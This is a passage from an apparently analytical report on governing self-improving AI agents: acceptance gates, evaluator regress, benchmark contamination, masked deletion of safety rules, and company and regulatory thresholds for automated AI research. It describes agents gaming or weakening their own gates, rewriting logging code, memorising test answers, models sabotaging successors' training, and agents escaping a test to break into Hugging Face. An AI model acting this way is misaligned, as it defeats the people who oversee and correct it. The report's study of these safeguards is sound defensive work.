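The two Gödel machines, which used results from Pro, gained more than 26 points on that benchmark and almost nothing on others. ELITE gained nearly as much on Pro without using any results from it, so most of the improvement was apparently available to any agent with better tools for that kind of task. Using the scores added a few more points on Pro, along with changes that did not help elsewhere. The contrast was weaker with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. Both Gödel machines gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 8.7 for ELITE, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 8 on Polyglot, compared with 11.3 for ELITE. The two Gödel machines had only one run each with that model.

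This result shows weaker transfer than the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiments did. One possible reason is that the newer model started at 64% on the other two benchmarks, so it had fewer general weaknesses to fix.

The rule never measures improvement, but the agents improved a lot under it, apparently because most of the candidates were good to begin with. Ren and colleagues later tested the seven separate versions from the first successful round of one run. Six of them scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on Pro, compared with 60% for their parent, and the seventh scored 3.3%. When six out of seven proposals are large improvements, a gate is useful mainly for rejecting versions that fail badly. Without the checks, the final agents averaged 59.4% on Pro and 45.3% on Polyglot, which is worse than if they had never changed.

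Two of the five changes the rule accepted in that run lowered the score, and the system had no way to detect this. The agent still ended at 86.7%. An agent that is already close to the best its model can do will probably generate fewer good proposals, so the lack of any measurement should matter more then. In one test with a better starting agent and a stronger model, ELITE still raised the Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3%, so that agent had not yet reached this point.

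Ren and colleagues also tried the opposite rule, selecting the version with the best score on 30 Pro tasks each round. In a single run it reached 91.7% on Pro, higher than anything else they tested, but it did worse than ELITE on the other two benchmarks, which is a small-scale example of proxy drift.

### How far can the coding benchmarks be trusted?

Nearly all of this evidence involves SWE-bench Verified, which has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

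The language model stays fixed while the agent around it changes, so anything the model memorized from the leaked problems can inflate the scores both before and after the changes. This wouldn't explain the difference between the scores unless a change helped the model use what it had memorized. An increase on SWE-bench alone can't rule that out.

At least 82 problems, about a sixth of the benchmark, have faulty tests that can reject correct work. An agent can pass these tests only by matching details that the task never mentioned, and a search that runs for thousands of attempts may produce agents that do this. The faulty tests matter most when scores are near the maximum. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent scored 50%, so it still had many sound problems left to solve.

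Testing on fresh tasks is the best remedy, and Wang and colleagues ran the most useful test of this kind. They first ran their system on all 500 problems, where the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then tested the agent on the 207 problems in another collection, SWE-bench Lite, that were not among the 500. It scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, so it improved by about 5 points on problems it had not practised on. The claim that it matches human design is based on a comparison with SWE-agent, a leading agent built by people, which scored 39.6% with the same model, a difference of one problem.

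On SWE-bench-Live, which has newer problems, the agent scored 27.0% with a newer model, against 24.7% for the previous leader. This is some evidence that the agent's performance doesn't depend on leaked problems. But the comparison is with other people's systems, not the starting agent, so it doesn't show how much of the score came from self-modification.

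## How can an acceptance rule be protected and tested?

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own tools and prompts, but not the benchmarks that scored new versions or the procedure that chose among them. An agent that is allowed to change everything about itself can also change its acceptance rule. Suppose a new version of the coding agent fixes more bugs but also lowers the improvement required of the next version. The current rule counts only fixed bugs, so this version passes, and every later version faces a weaker test.

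Wang and colleagues' Two-Gate rule, which requires both a measured gain and a limit on capacity, works only if the agent can't weaken it. Another gate could review changes to the rule, but the agent could change that gate too. Wang and colleagues call this a regress and don't claim to have fully solved it. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, notes that earlier work on building a real Gödel machine faced the same choice between an endless series of evaluators and one that the designers simply declare fixed.

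### Where the regress can stop

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) sorts self-improving systems by who may change the evaluator during a run. The evaluator may stay fixed, people may change it, or the system may change it. If the system changes it, a fixed outside reference may or may not control the change. The regress remains open only when the system changes its evaluator without such a reference.

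The simplest solution is an acceptance check that the agent can't edit. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes one for an agent that proves that encryption code meets its specification. A round of work fails if the agent edits the specification, the proof checker's configuration, the surrounding test software or any file marked as frozen, so the agent can't succeed by proving something easier. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to tests. The agent may still write its own tests for debugging, but a separate audit compares the proposed version with the current one on cases that the agent didn't choose and can't see.

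*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends keeping final approval, root permissions and the authority to restore earlier versions out of the candidate's reach. This recommendation is an inference from known cases of tampering, and the survey says the boundary still needs to be tested for effectiveness. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* lists several ways to enforce such a boundary, including hardware restrictions and outside approval systems, and warns that each has limitations.

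A fixed gate also keeps its faults. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) lets a gate tighten itself but never loosen itself. This would stop the candidate that lowers the required gain. But a gate that only tightens may eventually reject everything, including engineers' corrections if they have to pass through it.

Wang and colleagues suggest letting the agent change the gate if each change provably preserves the property the gate protects, which they call an invariant. Their invariant is a limit on the predictors the agent can ever reach. If the limit is polynomials of degree 10, for example, the agent may install faster code for measuring errors but may not raise the limit to degree 1,000. If the first gate has the property and every accepted change preserves it, every later gate has it too.

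The invariant must include everything the designers want to keep. For example, a new gate could respect the capacity limit but no longer require any measured gain, and the agent could then accept changes that make it worse. Something must also check that each change preserves the invariant. If the agent may rewrite that checker, those rewrites need checking too. If the checker relies on proof, the Löbian obstacle limits what it can prove about its own replacement.

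### A protected layer and its records

Wu and colleagues protect more than the gate's code. The agent may change its model, its training procedure and the code it uses for its tasks. The protected layer contains the evaluator, access to the test data, the program that runs the statistical test and the record of how much of the error budget is left.

The record of testing matters as much as the test. Suppose a computer crashes halfway through a comparison that is going badly for the candidate. If the gate lost its record of the attempt and started afresh, the candidate would get a second chance without the first one counting. The record of how much of the testing budget has been used must therefore survive interruptions. Wu and colleagues think ordinary database transactions and hashes are enough for this. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the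 file does.

The guarantee assumes that the protected layer works correctly, and it doesn't cover changes to that layer. A certificate issued under the old rule shows that a candidate scores better under that rule, which is no evidence that a new rule would be sound. Anyone who changes the evaluator needs a separate argument for the change and has to account for the error budget already used.

### Referring decisions to people

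People can also make the final decision. The theorem that no automatic gate is both sound and complete doesn't apply in that case because, as Moser and colleagues point out, a gate that relies on a person's decision isn't a computable procedure. But this doesn't show that people will decide correctly, and an engineer who sees only the same 100 test results that an automatic gate uses has no better evidence.

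People also have little time to review changes, so a rule has to select which ones they see. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, propose that a change may go live without human approval only if the old version has been kept and the gate has been measured and found reliable enough. The gate can accept a change, reject it as worse, or refuse to decide without a person. When it refuses, the platform records what was missing so that the change doesn't wait unnoticed.

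One research team lets edits to prompts, tools and skills run unattended on its own platform but requires a person's approval for changes to weights. The team drew up this rule after building the platform and tested only prompt edits from start to finish. It couldn't show that weaker gates accept worse changes. The trend in its main experiment pointed that way, but the team estimates that confirming it would take about 220 test tasks instead of the 20 it had.

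### Is it still the same agent?

Every acceptance rule compares a candidate with an incumbent, so someone must be able to tell which program is the incumbent and what it was like before. Perrier observes that for ordinary software, this information comes from outside the program, through version control, cryptographic checks and company records. A system that can edit its evaluators and its model of itself can also edit the means of checking whether it is still the same system.

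Suppose the coding agent describes itself as "an agent that passes all its safety tests", and a change replaces those tests. The new version could fail the old tests and still truthfully give the same description, so the description no longer shows that anything important has stayed the same. The agent might also make two changed versions of itself. Both may satisfy its criterion for being its continuation, and only an outside rule can decide which one inherits its permissions.

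Perrier expresses this with three operations. U updates the system, D applies the tests the system uses to distinguish its features, and R produces the system's self-description. If an update changes the tests, the order of U and D matters, so UD − DU isn't zero. If R consists of sums and products of D and operations whose order with U doesn't matter, then UR − RU is a sum of terms that each contain UD − DU. Unless those terms cancel, describing the system and then updating the description gives a different result from updating the system and then describing it.

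The algebra is simple and doesn't show that such a system would behave badly. Perrier names the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of the problem but elsewhere in the paper lists it among systems with fixed benchmarks, so clear current cases may be rare. The company should still identify each version by a hash in its own records and keep some of the original tests, instead of relying on the agent's account of itself.

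### Stating what the gate approves

A test of a gate means little unless its designers have stated what the gate approves. Wu and colleagues distinguish approving a trained model from approving a way of training models. If one model does better on new images, the company has evidence for installing it. Before adopting the training method, the company would need to repeat the training several times, because the next run might produce a worse model.

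The designers also have to list what the agent can change. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* lists outputs, weights, memory or skills, prompts and code, training data, the part that proposes improvements, the evaluator, and the system's model of the world. The gate needs an equally exact description. Wang and Qi found that the same written instructions worked with one language model as judge and failed with another, so they treat a gate's reliability as unknown once its model or settings change.

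### Trying the gate on known cases

One of the gates on Wang and Qi's platform used a language model to score the variety of a set of training examples. It was supposed to lower the score when too many examples came from the same starting task. In the configuration the platform used, it gave 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the set was. The platform reported no error, and its operators had assumed the gate worked because it always returned a score. Nine of the 37 configurations they tried failed this way.

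They recommend two checks that take little effort. The first removes all information about the property the gate is meant to assess. If the scores stay the same, they don't depend on that property. The second confirms that each technical setting the gate relies on has taken effect. Three of theirs had not. Rewriting the instruction as a definite limit also helped. When told to give at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half the examples, the gate did so in all 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the original wording.

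A gate that does respond to its input will still make errors, and the designers have to count both kinds. Wang and Qi had a language model judge 80 attempts at airline customer-service tasks and compared its verdicts with a trusted program:

| | Program: success | Program: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: success** | 30 | 4 |
| **Judge: failure** | 8 | 38 |

The judge wrongly passed 4 of 42 failures, or 10%, and wrongly failed 8 of 38 successes, or 21%. Wang and Qi combine the four counts into a single measure of strength, the Matthews correlation:

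(30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46) ≈ 0.70

The numbers under the root are the row and column totals. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a judge that always gives the same verdict counts as 0. Such a judge can still have high simple accuracy. If 90 of 100 attempts succeed, a judge that passes every attempt is right 90% of the time.

The 10% figure is less certain than it looks because all four wrong passes came from repeated attempts at one task. Wang and Qi put the upper limit near 37% when they count tasks instead of attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a judge passes at most 5% of failures, testers need it to make no mistakes on about 59 different failing tasks. A judge that wrongly passes 5% of failures would have a 0.95⁵⁹ chance of making no mistakes on 59 tasks, or just under 5%.

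### Safeguards that cover for each other

Testers can also plant whole changes whose value they know. So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, gave gates a series of candidates that each lacked one safety rule. The agent used apps on people's behalf, and its notes sometimes contained another user's password. Four written rules guarded against using it, and two of them were each enough alone. Deleting one of these therefore caused almost no visible harm, which So and colleagues call a masked deletion. They also tried edits that truly raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points:

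| Gate, comparing both versions on 40 tasks | Accepts a masked deletion | Accepts the useful edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate solves more tasks** | 63% | 96% |
| **Statistical test at the 20% level** | 17% | 54% |
| **Statistical test at the 5% level** | 5% | 8% |

The strictest gate protects the safety rules mainly by rejecting nearly everything, which testers would have missed if they had tried only bad changes.

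An acceptance rule that checks directly for harm can still accept harmful changes. In one run, a gate that rejected any change causing new harm in its test batch accepted three deletions in a row. The final agent misused passwords 2.5% of the time with its usual language model, but 57.5% of the time with a weaker model that relied on different rules. With two stronger models, the rate was 5% or less.

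Testing on more tasks can make an acceptance rule less safe. In a second environment, one safety rule lowered the agent's success rate by 15 points. All six agents kept their protection under a statistical test on 20 tasks, but all six lost it under the same test on 40 tasks, because the larger test was better at detecting the real gain from deleting the rule.

So and colleagues propose freezing the safety text, though new text elsewhere can still weaken its effect. They also propose testing each candidate with one safety rule removed at a time and accepting it only if the remaining rules still prevent the harm. With this test, none of six agents in the password experiment lost its protection, compared with five of six under the gate that only counted solved tasks. The evidence covers two environments with four rules each, and in most runs the researchers introduced the deletions themselves.

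### Proofs, repeat tests and saved copies

Designers can have a computer check the mathematics behind a gate. Moser and colleagues provide Lean proofs of three theorems: no perfect gate exists, no perfect searcher exists, and a search within fixed limits can keep its guarantees. Their results on gates that make random choices and on accepted changes that lower the true score have only ordinary written proofs. A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that a company's gate fits those definitions.

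*Falsifiable Release Gates* reports a machine check that no action bypasses its controls in any of 291 states, but the check covers only the system as described. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes running the gate on the same stored cases at regular intervals, because it may stop working as the code and tasks around it change. People complain when a gate starts rejecting good work, but wrong acceptances are much easier to overlook. The agent itself also needs occasional tests under a longer time limit, as Moser and colleagues recommend.

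The company also has to keep a copy of the version being replaced. When Wang and Qi restored a saved prompt, the agent's results matched the original's as closely as two runs of the unchanged agent matched each other. When they had a language model write a change to undo the edit without seeing the old prompt, the outcome differed from the original's on 10% to 25% of tasks, compared with 2% between two runs of the unchanged agent. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) suggests recording every self-modification as an event, so that engineers can replay a run with and without that change, but doesn't test this on a self-improving agent.

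Restoring the old version doesn't undo what the new one did in the meantime. In Wang and Qi's experiment, three accepted changes altered the results of 17% of tasks beyond the normal variation between runs. Successes turned into failures about as often as the reverse, so the average score hardly changed.

### A specimen rule for the coding agent

The following rule applies these principles to the company whose agent repairs bugs. The numbers are only examples.

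| Clause | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| **1. Scope.** The agent may propose changes to its prompts, memory file and tool code. It can't write to the gate, the test cases, the records, the logging code, its permissions or the stop button. | The agent weakens its gate or becomes harder to monitor and stop. |
| **2. Object.** The gate freezes the whole candidate, including its language model and settings, and records its hash. The company installs only the version with that hash. | The installed agent differs from the one tested. |
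| **3. Task.** Both versions attempt the same bug reports, all of which arrived after the freeze. The candidate must pass a statistical test for repairing more of them, using a share of a 5% lifetime error budget. | Leaked answers, easier cases, lucky winners and errors that add up. |
| **4. Goal.** On hidden reports where closing the report and repairing the software require different actions, the candidate must repair the software at least as often as the original agent did. | The agent starts to aim for closed reports. |
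| **5. Safeguards.** Safety rules stay word for word. In a sealed test, the candidate may cause harm in at most 5% of trap tasks, even with any one rule switched off. | Overlapping safeguards disappear one by one. |
| **6. Refusal.** The gate refers the decision to an engineer if a record or saved copy is missing, or if nobody has measured its error rates with its present model and settings. | A gate has stopped working without an error message. |
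| **7. Restoration.** The company keeps every incumbent and gives its replacement a tenth of the work at first. During this period, an engineer approves any action that nobody could undo. | A wrong acceptance does lasting damage. |
| **8. Repeat tests.** Every three months, and whenever the language model changes, engineers compare the current agent with the original under a ten-hour limit. They give some rejected candidates the same test and try the gate on stored good and bad changes. | The true score falls while the proxy score rises, or the gate gets worse. |
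| **9. Amendment.** The agent may suggest changes to this rule, but only engineers can make them, with a written argument that covers the error budget already spent. | The regress of gates. |

In the opening example, the candidate that had memorised eight test answers would now fail the task clause, because the reports are new. The candidate that rewrote its logging code would fail the scope clause. The slow candidate that could fix difficult bugs would still fail at first, but engineers might rediscover it in a repeat test.

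The candidate with better search code should pass, but a company that receives 50 reports a week would need more than a year to collect the 3,200 reports that Wu and colleagues' formula requires. The rule therefore suits large changes, and a company might reasonably use a less strict one for small edits that it can easily undo.

Rare disasters remain possible. The safeguards clause allows harm in up to 5% of trap tasks. Testers would need about 3,000 cases without a failure even to show that harm occurs in at most one case in a thousand. The goal clause detects only the changes in goals that its tests were designed to find.

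The gate may also make errors more often on the agent's own proposals than on planted changes, because the agent may increasingly propose changes that the gate misjudges. The task clause guards against this with new bug reports and an error budget, but the goal and safeguards clauses reuse their hidden cases, so engineers would have to replace those cases regularly.

The rule also depends on the people who maintain it. If an engineer approves a bad amendment, every later decision uses the weaker rule, and the company may not find out until the next repeat test.

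## What do developers and regulators require before AI changes itself or builds its successor?

The example rule for the coding agent compares a proposed new version with the current one and states what counts as a pass. The rules that AI companies have written for themselves mostly set out when a model has become good enough at AI research to be dangerous, and what safeguards it then needs. They hardly address whether the next model is better than the current one, a question that regulators of medical software do ask.

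### Thresholds for automated research

The main company rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026 version), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers the rule** | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | *High:* the model helps every researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. *Critical:* AI research is fully automated, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
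| **What evidence it asks for** | A published report on the risks and safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A safety case, which is an argument that others can assess |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| **What follows if the evidence is lacking** | A delay, but only in certain competitive situations | No release at High, and no further development at Critical | No general release and no high-risk internal use, though development may continue |

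Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the combined effect of more computing power and better methods by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity probably wouldn't double the pace, because progress doesn't increase in proportion to the work put in.

The pace must also be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest it has sustained without such help. In July the company clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI only keeps progress from slowing. For example, progress might have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI assistance, but stayed at the usual 9 with it. AI would then have doubled the pace and be responsible for half the company's progress, but this wouldn't count. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend may simply continue, while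 the threshold is meant to catch progress that keeps accelerating.

Google's rule comes closest to requiring approval before one model helps build the next. It treats using a model to automate AI research as a high-risk internal deployment, which needs approval even if customers never use the model. But the approval applies only to models that have reached a threshold, and the only full assessment with a fixed deadline is the one due before a new model's first external release. A model could work on its successor for some time before that assessment is due.

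Anthropic addresses successors more directly under another heading, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It worries that models widely used inside AI companies could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about their own safety. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It adds that once research is largely automated, AI systems may produce much of the analysis behind that argument, so developers should consider whether the evidence itself is corrupt.

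These are recommendations for the whole industry, however, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if others don't. It commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then delays until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when every competitor with a model past that threshold has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither commitment applies if competitors are close behind and lack strong safeguards, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

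### When a company reaches its own threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met its research threshold. It based this decision on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress, according to the November 10 stock-market filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. But some of the policy's duties apply only to reports that cover a model past the threshold, so it matters whether Anthropic means expected or observed progress.

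The week before, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had access to confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. The policy, however, requires a doubling against both of its baselines.

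In an earlier filing, Anthropic said it did not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering changing its policy to preserve human control over this work. Similarly, Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's position that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". Neither company has published a test for determining when it would be safe.

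### A waiting period and a measure of prediction

On November 30 both companies made more definite proposals. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Fewer generations mean fewer chances of a ruinous change, and the wait gives people time to find faults before the next round begins. But because the rule requires no evidence about the model, a model with a hidden fault can still be used to improve later ones once the wait ends.

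In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes tying safeguards to capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the average logarithmic score. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1/8 has an average score of ln 8, or 2.08, and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

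So OpenAI would measure predictive gain, as Christiano suggested, but use it in nearly the opposite way. A gain would trigger a demand for more evidence, at first about whether people can still monitor the model, rather than license the model. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek news site InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the measure, perplexity, is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would also stay the same if a coding agent improved its tools but kept the same language model. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code.

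### What Claude should pass on

Anthropic also gives instructions to Claude itself through a constitution, published in January 2026, that describes how the model should behave. When Claude helps train other models, it should shape them only in ways that fit its instructions and the intentions of the people it works for. It should not steer them towards its own view of what training should aim for, or try to preserve its own traits. It should also keep the models it helps build understandable to people.

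Claude should give its successors the goals its makers want, even where those differ from its own. This is almost the reverse of tiling, in which an agent builds successors that share its goals. The instruction resembles the requirement that corrigible agents build only corrigible successors. If Claude's values are slightly wrong, a model that follows the instruction will not try to preserve the error in the next generation.

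An instruction like this is only as reliable as the training that instils it, so it can't be used to decide whether an AI may proceed. As a separate check, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for training processes or data that conflict with the constitution. If the AI that searches the logs has the same fault as the AI that did the training, both may miss it.

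### Changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a rule that works much more like the acceptance rules in the theoretical literature. A company that makes a significant change to a medical device normally has to apply for permission again, which is impractical for software that could improve every month. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, describes how this works:

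1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. None may alter what the device is for.
2. For each change, it writes a protocol that covers the data it will collect, how it will retrain and test the software, what result counts as a pass, and how it will release the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
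5. The manufacturer makes a change and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, it may release that version without another application. If the version fails, it records the failure and keeps the old one.
6. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application, and so, as a rule, does a change to the plan itself.

Suppose a program looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It flags 87% of patients who have one and clears 89% of those who don't. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on scans from more hospitals. The manufacturer agrees to test each new version on 2,000 scans not used in training, and to release that version only if it flags at least 86% of patients with a blocked artery and clears at least 88% of those without one.

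The first retrained version scores 90% and 89%, so the manufacturer releases it. The next scores 93% and 85%. It would miss fewer blocked arteries, but it fails because it would raise too many false alarms. The manufacturer then wants the program to detect bleeding as well. The plan doesn't cover that, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

The fixed minimums in this example prevent bio-creep from lowering the program's quality far below its original level, but they don't protect later gains. After the version that flags 90% of sick patients, the manufacturer could release one that flags only 86%. The Baseline policy that Feng and colleagues simulated has the same weakness. A better plan would also require each version to be about as good as the last. The example also lacks an error budget, so a manufacturer that kept retraining and testing could eventually pass by luck.

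The plan solves the regress of gates because the software can't change its own test, and the manufacturer can't change it without the regulator's agreement. But somebody must foresee the changes to the software. "Retrain on more scans" is specific enough to plan for, while "let the agent rewrite whatever parts of its code it thinks best" is not. The FDA's method would suit the coding agent if its company restricted it to a few known kinds of change.

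### The European rule and the Beijing statement

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also distinguishes planned from unplanned changes. It requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to show before sale that their systems meet standards for such things as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the maker did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those standards or gives the system a different purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the maker decided on in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

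A hiring program might retrain every month on the results of earlier hiring decisions. If its maker described this retraining and its limits in the first assessment, each monthly version can go into use without a new assessment. If an unplanned update removed the control that lets a recruiter overrule or stop the program, the maker would have to assess it again, because the update would affect whether the program meets the standard for human oversight. The Act therefore protects part of what this report calls the correction condition, but it does not require the new version to be better than the old one.

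Makers of this kind of software assess it themselves, and these duties do not apply yet. The duties also concern products, so they largely miss AI companies' use of one unreleased model to build the next. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act regulates the companies more directly by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but the developers choose the thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

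Scientists have made the broadest demand. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, produced a statement in Beijing signed by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others. They proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The proposal covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

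Because of the word "able", an agent that could build a successor alone would violate the statement even if it always asked first. Taken literally, the statement would also stop the coding agent from adding a useful line to its memory file without approval. It gives no criteria for approving a change, so an engineer who approves everything would satisfy it.

That omission matters more as the volume of work grows. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026). "Led" means it completed most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company. People may have approved everything that mattered, but these figures don't measure how closely they checked the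 work.

### Which conditions do the rules cover?

The rules in use or under discussion cover the task, goal and correction conditions unevenly:

| Rule | Better at its work | Right goals | Open to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's policy** | Not required | Recommends evidence that training has not produced dangerous goals | Plans logs and monitoring of all critical development |
| **OpenAI's framework** | Not required | No stated test | Requires safeguards but does not define those for Critical |
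| **OpenAI's November proposal** | Measures prediction, as a trigger | No stated test | People must be able to monitor the model |
| **Google's framework** | Not required | Considers the model's tendencies | Considers whether the model could undermine human control |
| **FDA change plans** | Measured against agreed limits | The device keeps its purpose | The regulator controls the plan |
| **EU AI Act** | Must still meet its standards | The system keeps its purpose | Requires human oversight |
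| **Beijing statement** | Not required | No stated test | Requires human approval, with no test for giving it |

None of the developers' rules requires proof or sets an error budget for a series of models. Developers judge again for each new model or reporting period whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so small risks can still add up, as Yudkowsky worried.

The companies and the FDA differ partly in purpose. A hospital wants to know whether the new software still finds blocked arteries, and testing it on 2,000 scans can show that fairly well. An AI company can usually tell that its new model is more capable, but it is much less sure what else the model might do, and nobody has an equivalent test for that.

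### Should developers judge their own models?

The best argument for relying on developers is that they have the evidence. Google points out that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into AI research than Google does, so its records of how much AI speeds up that research are a good guide to whether a threshold is near. Fixed tests also go out of date. In 2024, Anthropic gave up tests specified in advance because they could miss new risks or raise alarms too early, and because its most accurate tests kept changing.

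Developers have sometimes delayed or paused work on new models when no law required it. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and Amodei reports that the delay helped staff fix more than 18,000 security issues. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and says this put it at a competitive disadvantage, although InfoCom notes that TechCrunch links the pause to a series of safety incidents.

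Anthropic also argues that if a careful company stops alone, the world may become less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. The argument is serious, but any company can make it about its competitors. It supports common rules at least as strongly as it supports leaving each company to decide.

One argument against letting AI companies judge whether their own systems have reached a risk threshold is that the thresholds can be hard to apply to real events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if this did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, the company had to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the level might require a more severe kind of attack. When outside experts can't tell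 whether such an event reaches the threshold, the company has a lot of room to decide that it doesn't.

OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards "across all stages of the training process", according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic revised its definition of the research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, four months before it announced that it had met the threshold. It published both revisions, and a definition that proves unclear should change. Still, a developer that is allowed to rewrite its own threshold is like an agent that is allowed to rewrite its own gate, and the FDA doesn't give manufacturers that freedom.

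Anthropic has also admitted, according to UA.News, that it has not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and may fail to do so again. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked danger that no outside body had tested. A review of Google's update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new lower thresholds but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

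These arguments can largely be reconciled. The developers' superior knowledge is a reason to use their evidence, but not to give them the final decision. METR's review shows that outsiders can examine confidential data and reach a different conclusion about a threshold. Anthropic requires its reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, and a separate trust must approve its choice of reviewers. Anthropic could redact confidential material from METR's review, but METR could disclose whether it had done so.

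There is less agreement about giving outsiders the power to refuse approval. OpenAI wants international standards with common measures of self-improvement and rules that trigger an immediate review. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the company does not intend them to be used to license or approve models, and its November proposal leaves enforcement open. Anthropic goes further in its policy, accepting that outside bodies should probably decide which safety arguments are adequate. Under the current policy, though, a reviewer who finds an argument inadequate can publish that opinion but can't hold back the model.
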